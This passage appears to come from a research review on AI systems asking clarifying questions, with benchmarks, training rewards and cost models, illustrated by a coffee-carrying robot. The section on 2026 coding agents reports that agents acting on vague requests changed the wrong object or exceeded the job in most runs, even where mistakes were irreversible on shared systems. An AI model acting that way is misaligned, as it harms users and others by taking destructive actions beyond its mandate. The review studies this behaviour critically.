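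The researchers then gave the robot two features, one of them irrelevant, and had it learn a missing third. The reward it learned was closer to the true reward than that of a network trained on demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. This held even when novices had taught the missing feature in the simulator and the network had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to learn all three features from novices, the advantage was no longer reliable, perhaps because the errors in several features add up. The evidence therefore supports having people teach a feature that is missing from a nearly complete list, but not yet having novices teach the whole list.

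The researchers also told participants which feature to teach and showed them how, whereas the carpet user may not know either. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can teach a feature they only know implicitly. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

The network can only build features from the numbers it receives, in this case the positions of the robot's joints and of known objects. If the carpet isn't one of those objects, ten traces can teach the robot to avoid an area beside the table, but it will keep avoiding that area after someone has rolled up the carpet.

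For the carpet, writing a sentence would take the user far less effort than providing ten traces. A language model could turn the sentence into a measurable feature, as GPT-4o did for ALGAE by writing code. Traces are more useful when the user can show a feature but would struggle to describe it. One taught feature, for instance, was a zone around a person that reached three times as far in front of them as to the side.

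### Goal lists that grow during a conversation

Ordinary conversation can also add to the list. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), an assistant called GOOD keeps a list of goals written as sentences, such as "I want cocoa". The list starts with a single entry, "Unspecified".

After each reply from the user, the program prompts a language model to play a person with each goal in turn, and checks how probable the model finds that reply. For the "Unspecified" entry, the model plays a person with no stated goal. If that entry explains the reply best, the program asks the model to propose new goals.

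This is a working version of "something else", and unlike the fixed 0.1, it makes a prediction about anything the user might say. Suppose the list for the coffee robot has two goals and the user says "Mind the carpet." The model might give this sentence a probability of 0.001 from someone worried about the laptop, 0.002 from someone who wants the cup kept low, and 0.004 from someone with no stated goal. If the three were equally likely before, the probability of "Unspecified" is now 0.57, and the program looks for new goals.

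The trigger could also fail. A person without a goal is probably more likely to say "Whatever you think" than a person with one, so that answer would start a search even though no feature is missing. "Keep it low, and off the carpet" might best fit the existing goal about height, in which case the trigger would miss the carpet.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that proposes new sets of goals after every exchange and removes unlikely ones. In the paper's example, a user first asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and mentions "no dairy" only after a clarifying question.

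One variant ranks the sets by having a language model compare them in pairs. A win adds two points to a set's wins, a loss adds two to its losses, and a tie adds one point to both sets' wins or both sets' losses. The program then calculates:

estimated win rate = (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2)

The assistant acts on a set only if this rate is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty is low enough. Three straight wins give 7/8, or 0.875, which is enough. A set that has lost one comparison needs eight wins, so a single loss makes the assistant slower to act on it. The assistant can ask the user about sets that don't meet these conditions.

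GOOD counts how many of the current goals an outcome satisfies, without weighting them. "Keep off the carpet" and "keep away from my body" would count equally, so if no route satisfied both, the count would not determine which to give up.

### What GOOD achieved

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD as a grocery shopper, a simulated household robot and a programming assistant, with language models playing the users. They compared it with an assistant that used the whole conversation and one that used a summary. In each area, at least one configuration of GOOD did at least as well as both assistants on the final result, though it cost slightly more per round. GOOD also usually took more rounds.

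The standard of "at least one configuration" favours GOOD, which had seven configurations to each rival's one and so had more chances to score highest. GOOD's lead was smallest for groceries, where many different baskets would have satisfied the user. GOOD also scored far higher on whether a judge could trace its actions to its goals, but the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals, so the rivals had little chance of scoring well.

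Language models also scored the final baskets and actions. On a subset of the tests, their scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. These correlations give some support for the scores, but not for the simulated users.

A separate test by Ma and colleagues shows more clearly how much depends on the list. They had language models answer 30 multiple-choice questions by picking the best answer from a set of candidates. In one version, the candidates were rewordings of the five original options, so the right answer was always there. In the other, a model first wrote ten candidates based on the question.

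| How the system chose its answer | Right answer among the candidates | Model wrote the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing candidates in pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Asking GPT-5.4-mini for the likeliest candidate | 59% | 32% |
| Asking GPT-5.4-mini for a probability for each candidate | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini answering directly, without candidates | | 37% |

When the list was guaranteed to include the right answer, the choice of method made a difference of about 40 percentage points. Without that guarantee, all the methods did about equally badly, and a perfect ranking did no better than answering directly. This is the same problem as in the carpet example, except that the list contains the model's own candidates instead of the designer's three features.

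But the test had only 30 questions, so 37% and 33% are one question apart. They were also quiz questions, so the model had no user to ask. A user who hears the wrong candidates can say so, and the test can't show how often that would lead to the right one.

### Whether open questions remove the limit

One view is that language models have solved this problem. GATE's users can add any wish they can put into words, and some do, as in the remark about stealing bread for revenge. Together, the interviews in *LLMREI* also covered every requirement, though perhaps no single interview did.

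The opposing view is that the model does have a list, made up of the features its training makes it likely to mention. The model can ask "Does the carpet matter?", but that doesn't help the user if it never asks. The quiz test supports this view, as does the interview in which Mixtral kept returning to post-apocalyptic fiction. Ma and colleagues also cite research in which language models made confident assumptions early in a conversation and failed to recover from them.

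The first view is right that a text-based system can represent the carpet, which a robot with three weights can't, but that doesn't mean the carpet will come up. The model has to ask about it or the user has to mention it, and neither is certain. Li and colleagues' tennis reader, for example, needed a question about hobbies. If the model would raise the carpet in three conversations out of ten, the user would mention it unprompted in half, and the two were independent, both would miss it about a third of the time. But they may well be related, because someone who thinks it obvious that nobody carries coffee over a white carpet won't mention it, and a model that has learned from what people write may not either.

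Tests with simulated users measure this poorly. In GOOD's experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the assistant's questions and the users' replies, so the users were unlikely to have wishes the assistant wouldn't predict, apart from those the researchers had written into their profiles. A fair test would need real people with wishes the assistant wouldn't predict.

A question can at least let the user mention features that aren't on the list. A robot that accepts only "yes" or "no" loses any remark the user adds. Concrete cases also seem to bring unlisted features to mind, as the bread story did. The coffee robot could show the user a picture of the route it is about to take and ask "Is there anything about this route you don't like?" If the picture includes the carpet, the user can notice it there instead of having to remember it, even if the robot never considered it.

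## Whether current models ask when they should, and training them to

The systems described so far ask questions because their designers built them to. KnowNo uses a threshold set by conformal prediction to determine when to ask, and GATE is prompted to ask a question at every turn. Most people, though, give their requests to a general assistant or coding agent that isn't set up this way, so the model has to decide for itself whether to ask.

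### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 real bug reports from software projects, each with automatic tests for the repair. GPT-4o rewrote every report as a short summary that left out most of the code and error messages. GPT-4o then played a user who had the full report and answered only from it.

The models almost never asked clarifying questions without an instruction about asking. Each model then received either the full report or the summary, with one of three instructions. A good model would ask only when it had the summary.

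| Model | Instruction | Asked when given the summary | Asked when given the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | It may ask if anything is unclear | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | It should check that it has everything it needs | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Asking is critical to success | 82% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (2025) | Any of the three | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | It may ask if anything is unclear | 19% | 0% |
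| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | Asking is critical to success | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | Asking is critical to success | 94% | 93% |

The summaries left out more than real users usually do, so the gaps should have been easy to spot. The 2024 models are now outdated, but Llama's behavior shows why a test should also include complete requests. Llama asked about nearly everything, so it would score very well on a test that used only incomplete ones.

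A model that doesn't ask may have missed the gap, or may have noticed it and guessed anyway. The table doesn't show which happened. Still, Sonnet 4 went from 56% to 82% while asking fewer unnecessary questions, which suggests it could already recognise many of the gaps it had ignored.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the quality of models' questions separately, by requiring the models to ask. Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked when it had the choice, got more information from the user than any other model, but needed about six questions per bug. Sonnet 4 got nearly as much from four, because it searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find. Llama learned the least, asking vague questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?"

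Asking questions helped every model, raising the share of bugs it fixed by up to 74% over guessing from the summary. By asking, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given full reports, while Llama reached only 54%. Part of the remaining gap came from how models used the answers. For example, Qwen often searched the code for the files to change even after the user had named them.

So Qwen's problem was failing to start the conversation. Its guesses may also have been right unusually often here, because it sometimes filled in missing details correctly from its knowledge of these public projects.

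### What the models of 2026 do

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder are more than a year old, but newer evidence suggests that models still guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old copies of a program. Each job came in 32 wordings, some naming the exact object and others using phrases such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. A program then compared the system before and after the agent's work.

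In the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the job required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. The abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the target was vague. Wording that placed the job on a shared system, where a mistake would affect other people and could not be undone, barely made them less likely to act.

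The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, which they may have taken as a sign that nobody was there to answer. But people use agents in this mode, and an agent that isn't sure which object to delete can always stop.

Current models do much better when told to ask. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models were given 100 jobs based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork. Each model was told to clarify the critical details and first questioned a simulated client. One copy of the model then wrote the software, while another answered questions about what the client wanted. Using separate copies prevented the test questions from revealing requirements to the copy writing the software.

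GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about the client's requirements, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and Claude Opus 5 84.0%. But Astra's software passed all its tests in only 67 of the 100 jobs, and the weakest model's did in 39. Models that understood the client better also wrote better software, though general ability could explain both.

Astra may have had a small advantage in this test because the researchers had used it to extract the requirements from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers. Any requirement Astra overlooked in those conversations would also be missing from the questions.

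SWE-Clar can't be used to measure how often a model asks unnecessarily, because every request in it is incomplete. ClarifyCodeBench, which *CONTRA* (2026) uses, is better suited to this because it includes 80 complete programming tasks alongside 419 incomplete ones, and any question about a complete task lowers the agent's score.

### Why training can reward guessing

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. If one reply asks a question and the other answers confidently, people may prefer the answer even when it is a guess, because the question leaves the request unfulfilled. The question's benefit comes only in the next reply, which they don't see.

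Suppose the coffee robot on Tuesday's table earns 1 point for taking the right route and 0 for anything else. Taking the most likely route earns 0.5 points on average, while asking a question earns 0. Guessing would score higher on average than asking even if the robot were only 1% sure of the route. If the score instead covers the whole conversation and subtracts 0.1 for each question, asking one question that identifies the right route and then taking it earns 0.9.

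*ClarEval* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks for coding agents, which encourage guessing because only finished code can pass their tests. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) addressed the problem in the training data by simulating how the conversation would continue before deciding which reply was better.

This explanation is plausible, but scoring whole conversations isn't enough to teach a model to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward for the correctness of its final answer after any questions it chose to ask. After training, it asked a question in response to only 8.7% of ambiguous requests. It never asked before training, and a model can't learn that questions help without trying them. Most of the training methods below therefore reward or demonstrate the questions themselves.

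### Learning from better conversations

In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri and colleagues have a model question a simulated user and keep the questions that make the preferred answer more likely. They then train the model on what they kept. Suppose a user wants the cup kept away from their laptop. If the model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.02 at first and 0.20 after asking about electronics, the question goes into the training data. A question about the weather, which leaves the probability at 0.02, does not. (The numbers are illustrative.)

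Li, Wu and Meng point out that STaR-GATE selects conversations by their outcome and does not score each question separately. If a successful conversation contains one useful question and one pointless one, the model learns to imitate both.

Action-based contrastive self-training, or ACT (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to choose between asking and answering. It uses pairs of replies to the same request, one that asks and one that answers, with the better reply marked. Direct preference optimisation then makes the better reply more probable relative to the other.

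One test of ACT used PACIFIC, a set of questions, some ambiguous, about financial tables. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how many words the final answer shares with the right one. ACT scored 0.681 overall and 0.620 on the items where it asked first. The gain from such a method comes from learning when to ask, because the training does not measure how much each question revealed.

### Rebuilding a profile from broad to narrow

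For hidden personal tastes, Google researchers created training questions by taking user profiles apart. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started from descriptions of people's film tastes, which a language model had written from their ratings on the MovieLens site. They then took these steps:

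1. Gemini 2.0 turns the profile into a list, with entries such as genres, directors and humour, and ranks the entries from general to specific.
2. It writes a question that would reveal each entry, such as "What kind of movie genres do you like?"
3. The program removes the most specific entry, then the next, until the profile is empty.
4. Each removal gives one training example, in which the model sees the partial profile and has to produce the question that would recover the missing entry.

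Gemma 7B is trained to write the same questions as Gemini, without a reward. In the test it started from an empty profile and asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the rebuilt profile with the real one. Training raised ROUGE, their main measure of shared wording, from 0.40 to 0.68, and BLEU, a second measure, from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model asked about genre and era first, directors and visual style later, and special effects near the end.

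This order makes sense when a broad answer rules out many narrow questions. But the study measures how well the model recovers a text, not whether its film recommendations improve. The simulated user could also discuss only what the profile contained, and anything else counted as "No Preference". If a person avoided films with subtitles but the profile didn't mention it, the simulated user couldn't say so. The model therefore learns to ask about the kinds of features that Gemini and the profiles already cover, which is the same problem as with the missing carpet.

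The model also had to ask in every turn, so the test shows nothing about whether it would notice that it lacked a preference.

### Rewarding the question

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Their reward has two parts:

reward = correct format + quality of the question

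The format part checks that the model first writes its reasoning and then a question, each between the right markers. For the quality part, a language model rates whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, whether it follows from the conversation, and whether it helps to complete the task. The model gets no reward for succeeding at the task itself.

The training data are about 25,000 conversations about bookings, such as hotels and trains. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them from an existing collection and added ambiguities that only a question could resolve. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4 also played customers who wanted a booking.

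| | Bookings completed | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| The same model, trained to imitate good conversations | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| The same model, trained on pairs with and without questions | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt | 44.1% | 6.3 |

The small model caught up with a much larger one, and conversations became shorter because an early question prevented later confusion. Acikgoz and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning outperforms training on pairs, but their figures don't support that, since the difference is 0.4 points and the results for the pairs varied by about three points. Their pairs contrast asking with not asking, as ACT's do, so their results are some independent evidence for ACT's approach.

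SpeakRL doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. A reply with reasoning but no question earns only part of the format reward, so a model could do well by always asking. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to long or repetitive questions. They also used the same collection of conversations for training and testing, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

### Rewarding what the answer adds

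CIGAsk, the method of Li, Wu and Meng, gives credit for the user's answer. It compares how probable the right result is with and without that answer, according to a copy of the model that training doesn't change:

information reward = 0.3 × ln(probability of the right result with the answer ÷ probability without it)

In one PACIFIC example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, learned nothing new and then gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, heard "as of December 31, 2019" and gave the right figure, 73,260. Suppose the unchanged copy gives that figure a probability of 0.4 without the answer and 0.9 with it. The reward is then 0.3 × ln(2.25), or about 0.24. If the answer to the vague question raises the probability only to 0.42, the reward is about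 0.015. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

Unlike expected information gain, this reward needs the actual answer and the right result, so it is available only in training.

A second part of the reward teaches when to ask, using labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

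The model also earns the word-overlap score of its final answer. GPT-4o played the users and knew what each of them meant. These are the results on PACIFIC for versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Score of final answers | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that allows questions | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
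| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and information reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and reward for asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The untrained model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Training it to imitate conversations that contained questions didn't teach it to ask. The reward for timing produced most of the increase in asking, and the information reward made the questions more useful. On the items where the model asked, its final answers scored 0.768 with the information reward and 0.700 without it.

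CIGAsk still asks too often. Only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, making roughly three in five of its clarifying questions unnecessary. The same training worked much better on Google's Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. At those rates, about one in six of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

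The comparison with earlier methods is also less direct than it looks. On Zephyr-7B, the base model ACT used, CIGAsk scored 0.709 to ACT's 0.681, but the two papers tested under different conditions.

When Li, Wu and Meng used the model being trained to score its own questions, the final score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. The model's probabilities changed during training, so the same question could earn a different reward later, which doesn't happen when an unchanged copy of the model does the scoring.

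CIGAsk requires a known correct result for each request and a label marking whether the request is ambiguous. Financial tables provide both, but for a request like "Bring me my coffee", somebody would have to decide whether it is ambiguous, which depends on what else is on the table with the coffee. The experiments also used small models from 2024, so they show how much the training helps a weak model but not how much it would help a current one.

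Later methods target the same two skills. *CLEAT* (2026) reports asking for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 dataset and choosing correctly between asking and acting in 83.95% of all cases. The second figure is more informative, because a model that always asks would score 100% on the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first measures which kinds of missing information most harm software tasks, then trains the model to ask about those.

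### How well simulated users stand in for people

Language models simulated the users in Ambig-SWE, SWE-Clar, Google's film study, SpeakRL and CIGAsk. This makes it practical to generate thousands of conversations, but the results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble people.

Li and colleagues found with GATE that testing methods on users simulated by GPT-4 showed fairly well which ones work best with people for tasks about articles and email, but not for moral questions. Even where the rankings of methods agree, the simulated users may not answer as people do.

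The prompt for those characters instructed GPT-4 to answer "in the shortest way with minimal additional explanation". Real participants often volunteered more, such as the remark about revenge in the bread interview. A simulated user with that prompt can't reward a model for leaving room for such remarks.

Similarly, CIGAsk's users had to give only the one detail the model asked for, in under 20 words, and reply to vague requests by asking the model to be specific. This teaches the model to ask precise questions, but a person asked "Could you tell me more?" might well supply the missing detail, such as a year.

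A simulated user that answers badly can also spoil the training, because a useful question earns no reward if the answer to it is wrong. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), the results barely changed. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the final score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the trained model asked questions about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight conversations, the smallest model answered in line with the user's meaning only once. For example, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019" when the user wanted the change from the first quarter to the second.

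People also make such mistakes, but none of these studies measured how human mistakes would affect training. Simulated users have another advantage over people, because someone wrote down each one's complete wish beforehand. The email participant who forgot about .edu addresses had no complete wish, and a coffee drinker who has never thought about the laptop doesn't have one either. A model trained only on users who already know what they want gets no practice with people like these.

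## Weighing better accuracy against the user's time and effort

Anyone who trains a model to ask clarifying questions has to decide how much to penalize each one. CIGAsk subtracts 0.3 points for a question about a clear request, and SpeakRL subtracts nothing. Neither penalty comes from users, who spend time and attention on the questions.

### When a question pays for itself

A question is worth asking if it reduces the expected harm from mistakes by more than the burden of answering it. For Tuesday's table, the coffee robot assigns probabilities of 0.5 to the laptop, 0.3 to the person and 0.2 to height. Suppose the user always answers correctly, each question takes them a minute, and a wrong route loses them ten minutes.

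If the robot acts at once, it protects the laptop and is wrong half the time, so it loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 minutes on average. If it first asks about the laptop, it knows the right route after a "yes". After a "no" it guesses that the person matters and is wrong four times in ten, so the average loss is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 3 minutes. If it follows a "no" with a question about the person, it always finds the right route and asks 1.5 questions on average.

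| Plan | Mistake costs 10 minutes | Mistake costs 3.2 minutes | Mistake costs 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 5 | 1.60 | 1 |
| Ask about the laptop, then act | 3 | 1.64 | 1.4 |
| Ask about the laptop and, after a "no", about the person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When a mistake loses only two minutes, the robot should act without asking. In the middle column, a robot that compares only acting now with asking one question first will act, because 1.60 is less than 1.64, and so miss the better plan of asking up to two questions.

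Asking is less worthwhile when the user's answers are unreliable. If one answer in ten is wrong and a mistake wastes ten minutes, the plan with one question takes 3.8 minutes of the user's time on average, and the plan with up to two questions takes 2.95. Both still take less time than acting without asking.

The rule also excludes questions whose answers would change nothing, like the laptop question on Monday's table. *CONTRA* applies a similar test to programming. It generates programs for the different possible answers to a question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. *CONTRA* had the best F1 score of the methods compared with four coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. F1 is high only when an agent asks most of the necessary questions and few others.

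### Inferring many features from a few answers

A request to plan a holiday leaves dozens of features unspecified, and few users would answer a question about each one. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) works out how many questions to ask when each answer also helps predict the other answers.

In their model, users belong to one of two groups, such as travellers on a budget and travellers who want luxury. Every trip has n yes-or-no features, and the two groups want opposite things on all of them. Individuals vary, so each preference flips with probability p, as when a budget traveller splurges on one dinner. The system knows the size of the groups and the value of p. It asks about k features and guesses the rest:

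utility = n − k − number of wrong guesses

The penalty for a question is therefore the same as for a wrong guess. Because a guess about a feature would be right at least half the time, asking about it is worthwhile only if the answer also improves the guesses about other features.

Suppose there are ten features and the groups are equally large. Without a question, the system gets half the features right on average, for a utility of 5. If it asks about one feature and assumes the same answer for the other nine, each guess is right with probability (1 − p)² + p². At p = 0.1 that is 0.82, so the system makes 1.62 wrong guesses on average and the utility is 7.38. At p = 0.4 the utility is only 4.68, which is worse than not asking. Asking breaks even at p = 1/3. A second question doesn't help. If its answer agrees with the first, the guesses stay the same, and if it conflicts, each remaining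 guess has a 50% chance of being right.

Maximising average utility can be unfair when groups differ in size. Suppose there are nine features, nobody deviates from their group, and 90% of users belong to the larger group. A system that guesses gives the majority a utility of 9 and the minority 0, an average of 8.1. Asking one question would give everyone 8. A system that maximises the average won't ask, so one user in ten gets a result that is wrong on all nine features.

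Park and colleagues therefore also consider objectives that give more weight to badly served users. They raise each utility to the power 1 − γ before averaging, where a larger γ means a stronger aversion to inequality. When γ is 0.5, this means averaging the square roots of the utilities. In the example, guessing then scores 2.7 and asking scores 2.83, so the system asks.

Increasing γ further doesn't always lead to more questions. At the extreme, only the worst-off users count, and there may always be a user who wants the opposite of every guess. The system can then only make such users as rare as possible. Each question leaves it with fewer guesses, which makes it more likely that all of them are wrong, so it asks nothing.

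Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked. They counted each question asked as 0.3 wrong guesses. For the average user, one or two questions didn't improve the guesses enough to be worth asking, but three did, and four was the best number. With γ at 5, the best number was nine, and with γ at 10, it was all ten.

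The last result depends on how the system guesses the preferences it hasn't asked about. Asking all ten questions gives everyone a utility of 10 − 3 = 7. If the system instead asks nothing and guesses that each person likes none of the sushi, it is wrong about exactly two kinds per person, so everyone gets 8, which is better at any γ. Asking about everything came out best only because the system guessed the likeliest preferences, which favours the majority. The example also shows a weakness in the score, since guessing that a customer likes nothing scores higher but is useless.

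The model assumes that the system has exact information about the population's preferences and that every question burdens every user equally. Park and colleagues name both assumptions as limitations.

### A price on every turn

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole conversation as a single partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of someone who acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. The assistant sees the conversation but not the task the user has in mind. At each turn, it either continues the conversation or commits to a task.

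After every turn, in a separate thread, the assistant also ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is the right one. The score uses the ranking at the moment it commits:

reward = 1.5 × position of the right task − 0.02 × number of turns

The position runs from 1 at the top of the list to 0 at the bottom. Moving the right task up one place is worth 1.5 ÷ 14, or about 0.107, which is enough to offset the penalty for five turns. Questions are therefore penalized far less than in Park and colleagues' model.

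Even so, some models committed early. GPT-5.4 did so after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average, depending on the type of task, and the Claude and Gemini models after about four to six. More turns did not always lead to better results, as the small Qwen3.5-9B used six to nine and had the lowest reward on shopping tasks.

Across 14 models, the right task was at the top of the list 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks, compared with 7% for random ranking. However, the models' average rewards were 0.64, 0.75 and 0.76 respectively, while an assistant that ranked the candidates at random and committed after one turn would average 0.73. When the models didn't rank the right task first, they tended to place it low. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the same models might do better in normal use.

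In a smaller test with more specific requests, 50 people played the assistant for five products and found the right one 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. With so few sessions, the people's lead over the best model could be due to chance. When the models worked from the people's transcripts instead, their median accuracy rose to 49.5%. The models could evidently identify the product from a good conversation, but they were weak at conducting one.

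Training Qwen3.5-9B on this kind of reward raised its success on shopping tasks from 15.2% to 23.6% and shortened its conversations from 8.9 to 7.9 turns. The share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%, but the share in which it chose the wrong task while its own scores showed it was unsure rose from 32% to 57.5%. Replacing confident errors with unsure ones is only an improvement if something uses the uncertainty, such as a final check with the user.

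The researchers chose the penalty of 0.02 per turn, and it's the same for the first turn and the tenth. Real users may find the tenth question much more annoying than the first. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users can't show frustration, get distracted or change their minds.

### What answering costs people

GATE's participants generally found an interview no harder than writing a prompt. They rated its mental demand on a scale from 1 (very little) to 7 (very high). Li and colleagues took the wording from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire.

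We can't use these ratings to work out how much effort each question takes, because everyone spent up to five minutes on the task whatever the method. The comparison also favours interviews because Li and colleagues told the people writing prompts to explain "all details" of their preferences, which is hard work. Someone who wants coffee would type or say five words, and answering even one question would add to that effort. Participants were also paid about $12 an hour to answer, while a person at home has other things to do.

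The wording of a question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. Merker and colleagues' robot, for example, reduced people's workload by telling them which feature to focus on. Poor questions waste that effort. Mixtral kept asking one participant about post-apocalyptic fiction, and the participant kept answering with some form of "no", which took time and gave the model almost no information.

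How often a system interrupts the user also matters. KnowNo's sorting robot needed help in nearly every trial, and few people would accept that from a household robot.

### How often coding agents stop to ask

Coding agents provide the best data on questions in everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Experienced users interrupted more often than new users (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%), but they also more often let the agent work without approving each step.

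Claude Code made 13% of these stops to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), which suggests that a well-chosen question could have prevented some of these interruptions. Claude classified the reasons for stops and interruptions, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

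*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much less asking. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. In Anthropic's study, Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The two groups of users differ, since the developers in *SWE-chat* were early adopters who chose to share their work, and the studies may also have counted different things as asking.

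Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Suppose that dealing with a misunderstanding takes the user ten minutes and answering a question takes one. A question is then worthwhile if it prevents a misunderstanding at least one time in ten. With so much pushback, there seems to be room for more questions, but questions wouldn't prevent ordinary bugs, and the paper doesn't report how much of the pushback came from misread requests.

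Requests for permission also interrupt users. In the Auto-review mode of the programming tool Cursor, a classifier checks the agent's actions. When it blocks one, it sends the agent an explanation so the agent can look for a safer way. Cursor reports that this mode interrupts users at least once in about 7% of chats. A system that asks clarifying questions could similarly make the agent search for the answer before it asks the user.

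### Ways to lower the burden

*Asking everything at once* reduces interruptions. If the coffee robot asks about the laptop and the person together, the user spends two minutes answering instead of an average of 1.5, because half the time the second answer is unnecessary. But suppose the user also needs two minutes to get back to work after each interruption. Asking one question at a time then takes 4.5 minutes of the user's time on average, and asking both together takes 4.

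The closest evidence is from SWE-Clar, the test based on freelance software jobs. Li and colleagues had two models either ask all their questions before coding or keep asking as they coded. One model passed 30 jobs only when it asked everything first and 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. Li and colleagues suggest that agents need to get better at working late answers into code they have already written. The models could ask over several turns before they began coding, so the test compared the timing of questions, not the effect of putting them all in one message. The simulated clients also had no other work to interrupt.

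The risk of asking early is that neither side may know yet what is unclear, like the email participant who forgot about .edu.

*Offering a default* means that the user has to respond only if they disagree. The robot could announce, "I'll keep the cup away from your laptop unless you'd rather I did something else." If listening takes ten seconds and half of users need another minute to object, the average time is 0.17 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.67 minutes, less than half the time for asking. But a busy user may let a wrong default pass. If each mistake wastes ten minutes, offering a default takes less time on average than asking up to two questions only if users catch wrong defaults more than about four times in five.

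Defaults also shift the burden to people with unusual wishes. The obvious default is what most people want, so in Park and colleagues' example, 10% of users would have to object every time and the rest would never have to.

*Remembering answers* spreads the time spent on a question over later tasks. If a mistake takes up two minutes of the user's time, guessing on Tuesday's table takes up one minute on average, and asking up to two questions takes 1.5. If the same situation comes up again on Wednesday and the robot has learned nothing from its guess, guessing both times takes two minutes in total, while asking on Tuesday and remembering the answers takes 1.5. A question that isn't worth asking for a single task may therefore be worth asking if the robot will serve the user for years.

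But remembered answers can go out of date, or apply only to the day the user gave them. Someone who protects their laptop during a deadline may not care about an old laptop the following month. People also change their minds within a single session, and changed requirements accounted for 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's data. The stored answers are also sensitive. Li and colleagues warn in their discussion of GATE that a little information about a person can reveal much more about them.

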